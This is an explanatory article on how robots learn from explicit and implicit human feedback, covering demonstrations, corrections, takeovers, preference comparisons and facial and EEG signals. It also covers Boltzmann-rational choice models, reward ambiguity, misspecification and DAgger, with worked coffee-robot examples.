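# Learning from human feedback in robot training: explicit and implicit signals

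## How people teach robots, and what makes a signal explicit or implicit

In robot learning from human feedback, a robot adjusts its behaviour to what people do and say around it. Researchers call feedback explicit when a person gives it deliberately, by performing a task for the robot, pushing its arm off a bad path or pressing a button marked "good job". Implicit feedback comes from behaviour that people don't mean as a lesson, such as a frown, a glance or the order in which they do their own work. Both kinds matter most outside factories. An engineer can program a machine to seal the same box all day, but nobody can program in advance how each household likes its kitchen run, so a home robot has to learn that from the people who live there.

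### A robot, a cook and a pizza

*Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) uses the example of a robot that passes ingredients to a person making pizza. The robot has a general recipe for pepperoni pizza but no information yet about this cook, who likes to put the pepperoni on before the cheese.

At every step the robot senses a state (what is on the counter and what is already on the dough) and takes an action, such as fetching the cheese. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick the next action from what it senses. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in a single attempt, such as making one pizza from bare dough to finished topping. A *reward function* scores behaviour according to what the person wants. A reward function that fits this cook gives a higher score to a trajectory in which the pepperoni arrives first.

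If the robot had that reward function, it could plan actions that score well. But people find it hard to write a reward function that always leads to the behaviour they intended. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats even a hand-written reward function as one more piece of evidence about what its author wants. The robot has to use people's behaviour to estimate the rest of what they want.

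### Teaching on purpose

In a *demonstration*, a person performs the task, or steers the robot through it, as an example to learn from. This gives the robot a whole trajectory, which contains a lot of information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot must reach a goal and should keep off a rug. If a person compares two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, the robot can conclude that walking on the rug is bad, but it learns nothing about the goal. When the person demonstrates a path instead, they choose it over every other path they could have taken, including those that never reach the goal, so the robot learns about both the rug and the goal. Demonstrations take effort, though. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, puts them among the signals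 that take the most concentration to give.

In a *correction*, the person changes what the robot is already doing, with a push, a control input or a few words. Much robot software doesn't learn from corrections. An article on Robohub describes a robot that is about to spill a drink when someone grabs its arm. The controller treats the grip as a disturbance, so the arm resumes its path and keeps spilling as soon as the person lets go. A robot that learns from corrections treats the push as evidence of how the person wants the task done. People can also correct a robot by moving objects in the scene, as in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026). Either way, the robot learns only that one option is better than another. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) treats a corrected path only as better than what the robot was about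 to do, since it may be a decent recovery rather than the path the person would have chosen from scratch. Correcting is less work than demonstrating the whole task, but the person has to be watching.

In a *takeover*, the person takes control while the robot is running and later hands it back. Many papers call this an intervention. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, describe a driver who supervises a self-driving car, grabs the wheel when the car skids towards the edge of the track, and gives back control once the car is safe. This gives the robot an example of how to recover from trouble it actually got into. Steering only when necessary is far less tiring than telling the car the right action in every situation, though the driver still has to stay alert.

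In a *preference comparison*, a person watches two of the robot's trajectories and says which is better. This takes little skill, and someone who can't roll out dough can still compare two attempts at it. But each answer only picks one of two options, without giving a reason, so a robot may need a great many of them.

*Evaluative feedback* marks behaviour as good or bad, for example with a button. Pressing the button takes a second, but it doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. People also forget to press it. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a study in which people played the arcade game Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot and could praise or criticise its play. They did not give feedback very often because they were trying to play the game.

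Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, found that mental load and perceived usability differ significantly between ways of teaching a robot. They argue that both affect the quality of the data people provide.

### Signals that people give off

In the doctoral dissertation *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) defines implicit feedback as signals that people convey inadvertently, without intending to comment on the robot's performance. The robot or its designers must infer what these signals mean.

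Facial expressions are an obvious source of implicit signals. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), people watched an automated agent do a task that determined how much money they would receive. The researchers trained a model to connect the watchers' facial reactions with the rewards in that task, then used the model to rank a robot's attempts at a different task, sorting objects. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) had people teach a humanoid robot a dance and analysed their gestures when it succeeded and when it made mistakes. Gaze is another source, since where people look can reveal what they are about to do.

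Brain activity is a third source of implicit feedback. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. It can detect error-related potentials, which are responses the brain produces when a person perceives a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) says these responses are attractive because they are involuntary, so a robot can use them without interrupting anyone.

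A robot can also learn from the person's own work. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, which uses a laboratory version of the pizza kitchen, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the same preferences guide both what the cook does and what the cook wants from the robot. A cook who reaches for the pepperoni first gives the robot a hint about what to hand over next time. Jeon and colleagues go further and count the state of a room as evidence. If shoes are lined up by the door, someone must have arranged them, so a robot can infer that somebody cares about how they are arranged.

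### Three meanings of "implicit"

Papers use "implicit" to mean three different things, which are easy to confuse when reading several papers.

The commonest meaning is the one above: the person was not trying to teach. Even this is less tidy than it looks, as the classification by Metz and colleagues brings out. They sort human feedback along nine dimensions:

- For the person: the intent (to evaluate, instruct, describe, or none at all), whether the expression is explicit or implicit, and whether the person volunteers the feedback or answers a request.
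- For the interface: whether the feedback concerns one behaviour or compares several, whether it concerns a particular instance, a general feature or the context, and whether the person has observed the behaviour or imagines it.
- For the learning system: how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers, how many values it can take, and whether the robot has other sources of feedback besides.

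Metz and colleagues list intent and expression separately. They define explicit expression as deliberate, yet they classify natural language as implicit because a computer must interpret a sentence before it can use it as a score. By their scheme, a person who tells a household robot "I was not satisfied" has given implicit feedback, which is odd because the complaint is so direct. Purpose is a clearer way to separate the two. If the person speaks in order to teach, the feedback is explicit, however much work the software has to do afterwards.

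"Implicit" is also used for what a teacher's silence means, which is better called *implied feedback*. Spencer and colleagues assume that the car is driving well enough as long as the driver leaves the wheel alone. That seems fair for a driver, but it is a poor general rule. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, sorted 227 people by how they used reward and punishment to teach a computer agent. The largest group, 125 people, usually rewarded correct actions and usually let wrong ones pass without comment, so their silence amounted to criticism. Only 6 did the reverse. Another 93 mostly responded to both right and wrong actions, and 3 seldom responded at all. The stakes probably explain much of the difference between the driver and these teachers. A driver who does nothing while the car leaves the road may get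 hurt, but the people in Loftin and colleagues' experiments, who trained an animated dog to chase rats, lost nothing by keeping quiet.

Jeon and colleagues use the words in yet another sense. They treat every human signal as a choice from a set of options, the *choice set*, and call the set implicit when nobody has shown it to the person. In a preference comparison, the set is explicit because the person sees both trajectories. In a demonstration, it is implicit because the robot assumes that the person could have performed the task in any way and picked this one. A demonstration is therefore explicit feedback with an implicit choice set, and a paper can accurately apply both words to it. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may be wrong about which options an implicit set contains. Suppose the cook puts pepperoni on first only because the cheese is still in the fridge. A robot that counts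 cheese among the options will wrongly infer that the cook prefers to put pepperoni on first.

### One act, two signals

Whether a signal is explicit or implicit depends on the person's purpose rather than the movement itself, so the same act can be either or both. In the AIhub interview, Candon gives the example of someone saying "Good job, robot" sarcastically. The words are praise, but the tone conveys something quite different, and a system that only transcribes speech would store the remark as approval. Candon had largely left spoken language out of the research up to then, partly because it is unclear whether it counts as explicit or implicit.

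When a cook puts an ingredient aside, the action is even harder to interpret. Candon reads it as an implicit sign that the robot handed over the wrong thing for that moment, but the cook may only be making room to work. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, people move objects to correct the robot on purpose. The motion would look much the same on camera in all three cases.

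Takeovers inherently carry both kinds of signal. Spencer and colleagues treat the driver's steering during a takeover as actions to imitate, the last stretch before the takeover as a set of bad situations, and the earlier driving as good enough. The driver chose the steering carefully but may not have meant to teach anything by the timing. Wang tested how much timing adds, using 876 corrections from 120 people. The way people changed the robot's path was especially useful for inferring their goal. The robot's behaviour just before a correction was a good predictor of when people would step in, and a method that used both kinds of information did well at both tasks.

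### Copying actions or inferring a reward function

A robot can use the same demonstration in two ways. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to copy the recorded actions in the situations where they occurred. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the person's actions, and the robot then plans actions that score well on it.

A robot that has copied one evening of a person's work in one kitchen may have learned to fetch from the second shelf and then the third, so it can fail if the shelves are rearranged. A robot that has inferred the rule "pepperoni before cheese" can apply it in another kitchen. But that inference depends on assumptions about how sensibly the person acts and what else they could have done, and a wrong assumption produces a wrong reward function. Copying doesn't require these assumptions, but small errors can lead the robot into situations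 that no demonstration covered.

This choice does not arise for most implicit signals. A frown contains no action to copy, and the cook's movements don't show the robot what to do, since the cook assembles and the robot fetches. Learning from implicit feedback therefore nearly always means inferring something about what the person wants.

### Less work for the person, more interpretation for the robot

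Explicit signals have a fairly plain meaning, but giving them takes effort and draws attention away from whatever else the person is doing. Candon's dissertation cites research showing that people give less feedback as an interaction goes on and tend to stop once the robot performs well enough for them. Implicit signals add no work for the person, but they need interpretation.

That interpretation can be badly wrong. Expressions vary between people and cultures, and Candon notes that people have smiled at robots' mistakes. Even a clear expression may have nothing to do with the robot. Candon often shows a clip of a woman in an online version of the Space Invaders study who looks confused and upset. An alien had just destroyed her spaceship for the first time, and she was wondering where it had gone, but she appeared to be reacting to her robot teammate.

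Implicit feedback may add no work while someone is using the robot, but it can require work beforehand, sometimes from other people. Many EEG systems require a calibration session for each user, and EMPATHIC needed people to react to one task before its model could interpret facial reactions to another.

Candon originally aimed to learn from implicit feedback alone but gave that up as too hard, and now argues for combining it with explicit feedback. Button presses are clear but rare, while reactions and actions are plentiful but ambiguous, so each might make up for what the other lacks. A puzzled look could prompt the robot to ask for a button press at a useful moment, or could qualify a press the person has already made. So far, the pizza experiment supports the idea firmly in simulation but shows only a similar trend with real cooks.

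### What each kind of evidence can show

That gap between simulated and real cooks is typical of the field, so it matters what kind of evidence supports a claim. Mathematical analysis can establish what a robot should conclude from a push or a press under certain assumptions about how people choose, but it cannot establish that those assumptions are true.

A *simulated teacher* is a program that gives feedback in place of a person. Researchers write its preferences themselves, so they can check the robot's conclusions against them. They have no such record of a real person's preferences. But tests with simulated teachers can be circular. Loftin and colleagues' simulated trainers generated feedback using the same probability model and error rate that the learning algorithm assumed, so good results mainly confirm that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. Candon also doubts that any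 simulation could reproduce the preferences and behaviour of one particular person.

Studies with real people avoid that problem but have smaller ones. Sessions are short, the task is usually a single game or chore, and not everyone finishes. In Loftin and colleagues' first study, 71 of 126 users trained at least one learner to the end, which may bias the results towards patient teachers.

Training runs on physical robots show whether a method works with real motors, cameras and delays. They are weaker evidence of how well it works for ordinary users, because the teacher is often an expert. Spencer and colleagues' method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert driving, but that result may not hold for someone who has never handled the controls.

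Researchers have to observe robots in everyday use to find out what people do in the third week, when the novelty has gone. Candon expects people to stop using a robot if they still have to repeat the same instruction after three days, and an hour in a laboratory cannot test that. But an observer in someone's home controls very little. If the owner stops giving feedback, the robot may have become good enough, or the owner may have given up on it.

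## Theory: reading a human signal as a choice

A robot that receives signals as different as a push on the arm and an answer to a question needs some way to weigh one against the other. Jeon and colleagues put both on a common scale by treating them as choices, which the person probably made because they preferred the result. They call this *reward-rational choice*. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had already interpreted demonstrations this way, and Jeon and colleagues extend the approach to pushes, button presses and the off switch.

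### The parts of the model

The robot starts with a choice set, the options it assumes the person had. A *grounding function* then translates each option into robot behaviour. This is needed because a reward function scores trajectories, and an option such as shoving the robot isn't one. Some options correspond to many trajectories. For example, an instruction to keep off the rug fits every path that avoids the rug, and the model averages the reward over those paths.

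Next comes a rule for how people choose:

P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × reward) over all options)

P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The person is more likely to pick a better option, but they may still pick a worse one. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the reward affects the choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. Researchers call someone who chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational*, after the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which has the same form.

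The robot then applies Bayes' rule. For each candidate reward function, it calculates how likely the person's choice would have been if that function were correct. It multiplies the function's previous probability by this likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This shifts probability toward the reward functions that made the choice more likely.

Exact calculation is usually impractical because real tasks have too many trajectories and candidate reward functions. Many methods therefore estimate only the best-fitting reward function. *MAVRL* (2026) instead approximates the full probability distribution over reward functions, using a separate choice formula for each type of feedback.

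### Five signals in the same form

Suppose a robot brings coffee to a desk. The short route passes over an open laptop, and a detour goes round it.

If the robot shows the owner both routes and asks which is better, the choice set consists of those two trajectories. The grounding function leaves them unchanged, since they are already robot behaviour.

A demonstration needs no translation either, but the sum in the formula runs over every trajectory the owner could have demonstrated. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) handles this by splitting the demonstration into single steps. Each step is a choice among the actions available at that moment, and the model scores each action by the long-run reward it leads to.

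A push on the arm needs an extra step, because the choice set holds every change the owner could have made to the arm's position at that instant, but the reward function needs a whole trajectory. The grounding function produces one by bending the path the robot was following. The new path keeps the old start and end, passes through the point the owner pushed the arm to, and otherwise stays as close to the old path as possible. The measure of closeness links neighbouring moments, so the path bends smoothly instead of jumping at one instant. The robot compares the bent path with those that other pushes would have produced. Since all of these end in the same place, the robot can't learn from the push where the coffee should go.

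Jeon and colleagues treat a press of a good/bad button as a choice between two trajectories, where "good" stands for what the robot did and "bad" stands for what the owner had expected it to do. They reject the more obvious reading, in which "good" means a high reward and "bad" a low one, citing evidence that people judge a robot against what they expected of it. Under their model, a robot that behaves exactly as expected has only an even chance of praise, however well it behaves. The robot can't observe the expected trajectory and has to guess it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which writes six types of feedback in the same form, instead attaches a numerical rating to the rated trajectory alone.

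An owner with an off switch chooses between pressing it, which stands for the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone, which stands for whatever the robot was about to do. If the owner presses it, the robot learns that stopping there was better than carrying on. (The section on safety discusses whether a robot should accept being switched off.) By the same formula, each moment in which the owner leaves the switch alone is weak evidence in favour of carrying on. This implied feedback is sound only if the owner is watching.

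A frown is less like a choice, because people don't select it from a set of options. A designer can still treat it as a weak version of the "bad" button. The formula then just describes how often this person frowns when displeased, which someone has to measure.

### A worked example

The robot starts by treating two hypotheses as equally likely. In the first, the owner minds coffee passing over the laptop, so the detour is worth 1 more than the short route. In the second, the owner doesn't mind, so the short route is worth 1 more because the coffee arrives hotter.

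The robot shows the owner both routes, and the owner picks the detour. With β = 1, an owner who minds would pick it with probability e ÷ (e + 1), or 73%, and an owner who doesn't mind would pick it with probability 27%. The first probability is e (about 2.72) times the second, so the odds that the owner minds rise from 1:1 to 2.72:1, which is a probability of 73%.

Later the robot takes the short route anyway, and the owner frowns. The robot treats the frown like a press of a "bad" button, but with β = 0.5, because faces are less reliable than answers. An owner who minds would frown with probability 62%, and one who doesn't mind with probability 38%. Multiplying the previous odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is the square root of e, or about 1.65, gives odds of 4.48 to 1, or an 82% probability that the owner minds.

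The robot can combine any number of signals this way, each with its own β, and a weak signal moves the odds less than a strong one. Ordinary inconsistency does little harm because it averages out. If the owner answers ten separate questions like the one above and picks the detour seven times and the short route three times, the odds that the owner minds are e⁴ to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

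### When the second signal misleads

Suppose the owner frowned at an email. The frown then contains no information about the coffee, so the robot should have stayed at 73% instead of moving to 82%. A more careful robot would allow for this possibility. If the owner reacts to the coffee only half the time, and is otherwise as likely to frown as not, the frown should multiply the odds by 1.28 rather than 1.65, which gives 78%. The absence of a frown can also mislead the robot. If the owner was looking out of the window when the coffee passed over the laptop, a robot that counts the calm face as approval will drop from 73% to 62%.

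The multiplication also assumes that the signals are independent once the owner's wishes are known. This assumption fails if the owner frowned while answering the question, so that frown and answer were one reaction. The frown then adds nothing, and the right figure is again 73%. The error grows with each video frame in which the software counts the same frown as a new signal. With ten frames, the odds come to e⁶ to 1, and the robot is 99.8% sure after one answer and one frown.

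Treating signals separately can also lose information. Jeon and colleagues note that a person who switches a robot off has usually decided against correcting it. They simulated a robot crossing a grid with patches of lava, where the simulated person could either correct the path or press the switch. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so pressing the switch made sense. A robot that took the rejected corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad than one that considered the switch alone. But when the simulated person chose between the two kinds of feedback at random, treating that choice as informative led to large errors. Jeon and colleagues conclude that ignoring the choice of feedback type is safer if the person seems bad at making it.

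### Where the exponential comes from

Jeon and colleagues derive the choice formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for something good enough. Suppose a designer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average. Many probability distributions fit that description. The exponential formula is the one with the highest entropy, which means it adds no further assumption, and the size of the shortfall determines β. This derivation is a good reason to use the formula when little else is known about someone, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

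In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) gives a different argument for the exponential formula, based on two conditions. Better options must always be more likely, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two options must depend only on how far apart they are in value, not on what else is on offer. With three or more options, only the exponential formula meets both conditions. With two options, many other formulas do too, because the condition on ratios rules out almost nothing. Comparisons, good/bad buttons and off switches all have two options, so this argument doesn't support using the formula for them. Pitis also intends the conditions as a standard for how artificial agents should choose, not as a description of how people do.

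Pitis also stresses that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the reward. An owner with β = 1 and a gap of 1 between the routes behaves exactly like an owner with β = 0.5 and a gap of 2. Saying that a person has a β of 0.5 is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the scale. When a robot combines signals, it matters how their coefficients compare, for example that a frown counts half as much as an answer.

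The condition on ratios is the formula's main weakness as a description of people. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. Painting half the buses another colour shouldn't make anyone more likely to travel by bus, but under the formula it does. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) showed in *LESS is More* that this matters for trajectories, which nearly always have similar alternatives. They asked 80 people online to choose a path round an obstacle and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, similar to the one already there. The exponential formula predicts that the left path's share would fall to 23%, but 41% of this group chose it.

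Their alternative, called LESS, gives a trajectory less weight if many others resemble it. It predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from what people did. Because that group had only 37 people, the result is better evidence against the exponential formula than for LESS. The formula's error also affects learning, because a robot that misjudges how likely a path was will draw the wrong conclusion from seeing someone take it.

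### Several reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even if people followed the formula exactly, their behaviour might not be enough to determine what they want. Suppose the robot's arm spills coffee once in every hundred trips over the laptop. One owner counts a spill as −100 and a clean trip as 0. Another dislikes any cup above the laptop and counts every trip as −1, whether or not coffee spills. For both of them, the short route has an average value of −1. If the detour has a value of −0.5, both will favour the detour and demonstrate it equally often.

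Now the manufacturer fits a steadier arm that spills once in a thousand trips. For the owner who hates spills, the short route now carries an average penalty of 0.1, and the robot should take it. For the other owner, nothing has changed. A robot that learned from demonstrations with the old arm cannot determine which owner it is serving.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguities of this kind remain even with unlimited demonstrations. They are often harmless, because the robot can use any reward function that fits the data if all of them lead to the same best behaviour. But they can matter when the robot moves to a place that works differently. If the reward can depend on how a step turns out, as it does with spills, the learned reward function may be wrong by any amount wherever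 the new place behaves differently from the old one.

The robot could settle the coffee case with a comparison, by showing the owner one clip with a spill and one without and asking which is worse. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person compares stretches of behaviour of every length, an unlimited number of times, and makes errors exactly as the formula predicts, the answers reveal the reward of every step that can occur. A person who never made errors would reveal only which option is better, because the error rate shows how much better it is. The rewards can be recovered this way only if the errors have the assumed form.

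In that ideal case, demonstrations would add nothing to the comparisons. Collecting both helps because real people answer only a limited number of questions. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of feedback reduces ambiguity when each rules out something the other doesn't. But they find that most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. They expect watching people in several environments to help more, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* applies this idea by choosing feedback from several environments at once. For the coffee robot, one demonstration with a steady arm may be more useful than a hundred with a shaky one.

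New environments don't remove a deeper ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a *planner* that turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An owner who always takes the detour may dislike coffee passing over the laptop and act sensibly, or may love it and always do the opposite of what they want. In the choice formula, reversing the sign of both β and the reward leaves every probability unchanged.

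Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the robot can't choose between these explanations by preferring the simpler one. The perverse owner is about as simple to describe as the sensible one, since the description needs only two extra minus signs. A person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way is simpler to describe than either. They conclude that a robot has to start with some assumption about how people's wishes relate to their actions, and that it can't get this assumption from watching people. One such assumption is a positive β, which means that people tend towards what they want, whatever their faults.

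### Options the person never had

A robot that is wrong about which options a person had will be misled by their choice, as with the cook whose cheese was still in the fridge. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the similar example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet.

The same can happen at the desk. Suppose a chair that the robot's camera can't see blocks the detour, so the owner demonstrates the short route because no other is open. If the robot assumes both routes were available and uses β = 1, each demonstration multiplies its odds that the owner doesn't mind by e. After five demonstrations it is 99.3% sure that the owner doesn't mind, although it has learned nothing about the laptop.

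Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward a robot loses when it has the wrong choice set. In simulated grids with lava, a simulated person gave the best demonstration available to them, and a robot with the right set was compared with one that had the wrong set. The robot with the wrong set typically lost no reward, because it made the same plan. They also proved that the average loss is zero under certain symmetrical conditions, in which the person would pick the same demonstration from either set and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, because mistakes in opposite directions then cancel out.

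The most harmful mistake occurs when the robot wrongly assumes the person could have chosen the best option and also leaves out options the person did have. The average loss in this case was about 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. In the two most similar kinds of mistake, the loss never exceeded 1.64. In one run of the first kind, both paths available to the person were long and crossed a lot of lava, and the person chose the slightly less bad one. Every other path in the robot's set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person preferred long paths through lava, when the person actually wanted short paths that avoided it.

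Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set, since this makes the worst case less likely. The advice seems right, but it limits the damage without preventing the error, because the peanut mistake comes from a set that is too large. A robot can catch the error only if the person does something the robot had thought impossible, and they recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default behaviour. Looking for the chair would work better than collecting more demonstrations.

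### A wrong model of the person

The choice formula allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. For example, they give too much weight to the near future and overestimate their control over chance events. An owner in a hurry may send the robot over the laptop every morning and regret it later. A robot using the formula would conclude that the owner doesn't mind, and would become more certain of this each morning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect every model of human behaviour to have such faults, since a complete one would have to answer most of the open questions in psychology. The important question is therefore whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the reward function.

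Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that both can happen. The bad case arises in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, yet for whom the robot's estimate has more than half the largest possible error, measured as squared distance. But that person would behave strangely, because the proof changes behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. They would be very likely to turn the wheel by exactly 10.3 degrees, for example, and very unlikely to turn it by 10.4.

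Their positive result assumes log-concavity, which rules out such people. Roughly, it means that as a person comes to care more about something, an option that has become less attractive to them doesn't become attractive again. Under this assumption, the expected error in the reward function is at most a constant times the gap between the assumed model and the real person. The assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems, so a designer who relies on the bound without checking the assumption may get a badly wrong reward function with no warning.

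Hong and colleagues then tested whether this reassuring result holds for plausible biases. They simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping as they moved on a grid, people who planned short-sightedly, and people who were still learning to land a spacecraft in the video game Lunar Lander. In each case, small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected landings from 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They built a policy that imitated these players, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards that policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the test used a single policy that imitated the pooled play of all ten people. The analysis also assumes that the data point to one reward function, which sets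 aside the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe.

A partly correct model of a person may be good enough. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the standard formula for a simulated person with a systematic bias greatly harmed the robot's estimates. In many cases, though, knowing the type of bias was enough. For example, a robot that knew a driver was short-sighted, but not how short-sighted, did much better than one that assumed the driver made random slips.

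People who don't yet know what they like are a separate case. An owner who has never had coffee delivered by a robot may need a week to find out whether they worry about the laptop. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that β describes how people fail to act on their wishes, not how they discover them. The paper therefore also assumes that a person's estimates of what they like approach the truth over time. If that holds, more data does help, because later choices are better evidence than early ones.

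### Something the robot cannot represent

So far, the true reward function has always been among the robot's candidate reward functions. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, consider a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want cups kept close to the table. The robot's reward function has no term for height above the table. Bayes' rule can only move probability between the existing candidates, so the robot attributes the push to something else and changes its behaviour in ways nobody asked for. Tracking uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot's uncertainty covers only which candidate is right and excludes the possibility that they are all wrong.

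They have the robot estimate β along with the reward instead of treating β as fixed. If some candidate reward explains the person's pushes well, the estimate of β is high and the robot learns as usual. If none does, the estimate is low and the robot should learn little from the pushes. Suppose an owner minds coffee being carried over the laptop only when the laptop is on, and the robot can't tell whether it is on. If the owner picks the detour five times and the short route five times, the best estimate of β is zero, because the choices look random to the robot.

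A low β is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be a missing feature, a careless owner or a clumsy interface. The warning can also fail to appear, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge. A robot with many candidate reward functions will usually find one that explains a single push fairly well, and will treat the rest as noise. More data helps if it is varied enough, because eventually no single candidate can explain all of it. The robot can then detect the misunderstanding, but it still has no term for height above the table, and someone has to supply one.

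### What defenders of the model reply

Critics have shown that the formula is wrong about people in several ways. Its defenders mostly agree, but reply that a robot needs some model of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports them, although it looks like an attack. If behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, designers have to make some assumption about the person, and they can either write it down and test it or leave it hidden in the software. Hong and colleagues add that under reasonable conditions a better model of the person gives a better reward function.

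Defenders have also let β vary, so that the robot can rely less on doubtful signals. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) advises estimating β separately for each type of feedback, and finds that this helps even when people are systematically biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for individual answers that probably reflect a bias. It deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's comparisons. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each question a separate β for every feature of the task. A value of zero means the person paid no attention to that feature when answering.

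These changes work well against noise and distraction but less well against a consistent error, because the robot needs another source of information to know which answers to distrust. The owner behind the blocked detour gives the same clear demonstration every morning, so any method that estimates β from consistency will rate that owner as highly reliable. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. For systems such as self-driving cars, they suggest that designers may need to fix some constraints in advance that feedback cannot change.

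## Theory: why copying errors accumulate and what takeovers add

Behaviour cloning avoids the modelling errors that can spoil an inferred reward function, but on long tasks the robot soon gets into situations that no demonstration covers.

### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a robot car has learned from recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. The car steers slightly too far left, and its camera now shows a view that appears nowhere in the recordings. It has no example of how to get back, so its next action is a guess, and a bad guess takes it even further from anything in the recordings. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this as a vicious cycle, in which each mistake changes the robot's next input, and credits Pomerleau with first observing it in 1989.

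Developers can easily miss the problem, because the policy may do well on recordings held back from training and still fail when it drives. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that a low copying error does not guarantee success. The demonstrations also have to cover the states the robot reaches when it acts by itself.

### How fast the cost grows

Let T be the number of steps in the task. Each step has a cost between 0 (ideal) and 1 (as bad as possible), so the total can't exceed T. Let ε be how often the robot's action differs from that of the person it copies, usually called the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length:

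robot's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The square appears because the robot can make a mistake at any of T steps, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps.

For a task of 100 steps and a robot that matches the expert 99% of the time, T = 100 and ε = 0.01. T²ε is then 100, which is also the highest possible cost, so the bound guarantees nothing even for a robot that copies this well.

A robot like this can fail completely. Suppose it always gets the first step wrong and would copy the expert perfectly at the other 99. Its average error is 1%, but if the first step takes it off the road, it may fail at all 100 steps. If it instead has a 1% chance of error at each step, and the first error still ruins everything after it, it fails at about 37 of the 100 steps on average.

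The bound improves if the robot learns to act well in the states it reaches by itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that in this case

robot's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε

Here ε is the robot's error rate in the states that it visits itself. The new term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always keep that added cost to 5 or less, the bound for the same T and ε is 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5, instead of 100. But if the robot can make a mistake that the expert can't recover from, such as driving off a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the bound is 100 again.

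The two bounds use different values of ε, so a robot doesn't automatically get the better one. A cloned policy with a 1% error rate on the expert's states may have a far higher error rate on the states it reaches itself. To lower that rate, the policy needs training data from those states.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method for collecting this data is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

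1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the robot trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs its policy and records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The robot adds the labelled states to all its earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and goes back to step 2.

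At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In some versions, the robot carries out the expert's action at randomly chosen steps, so that a poor early policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states.

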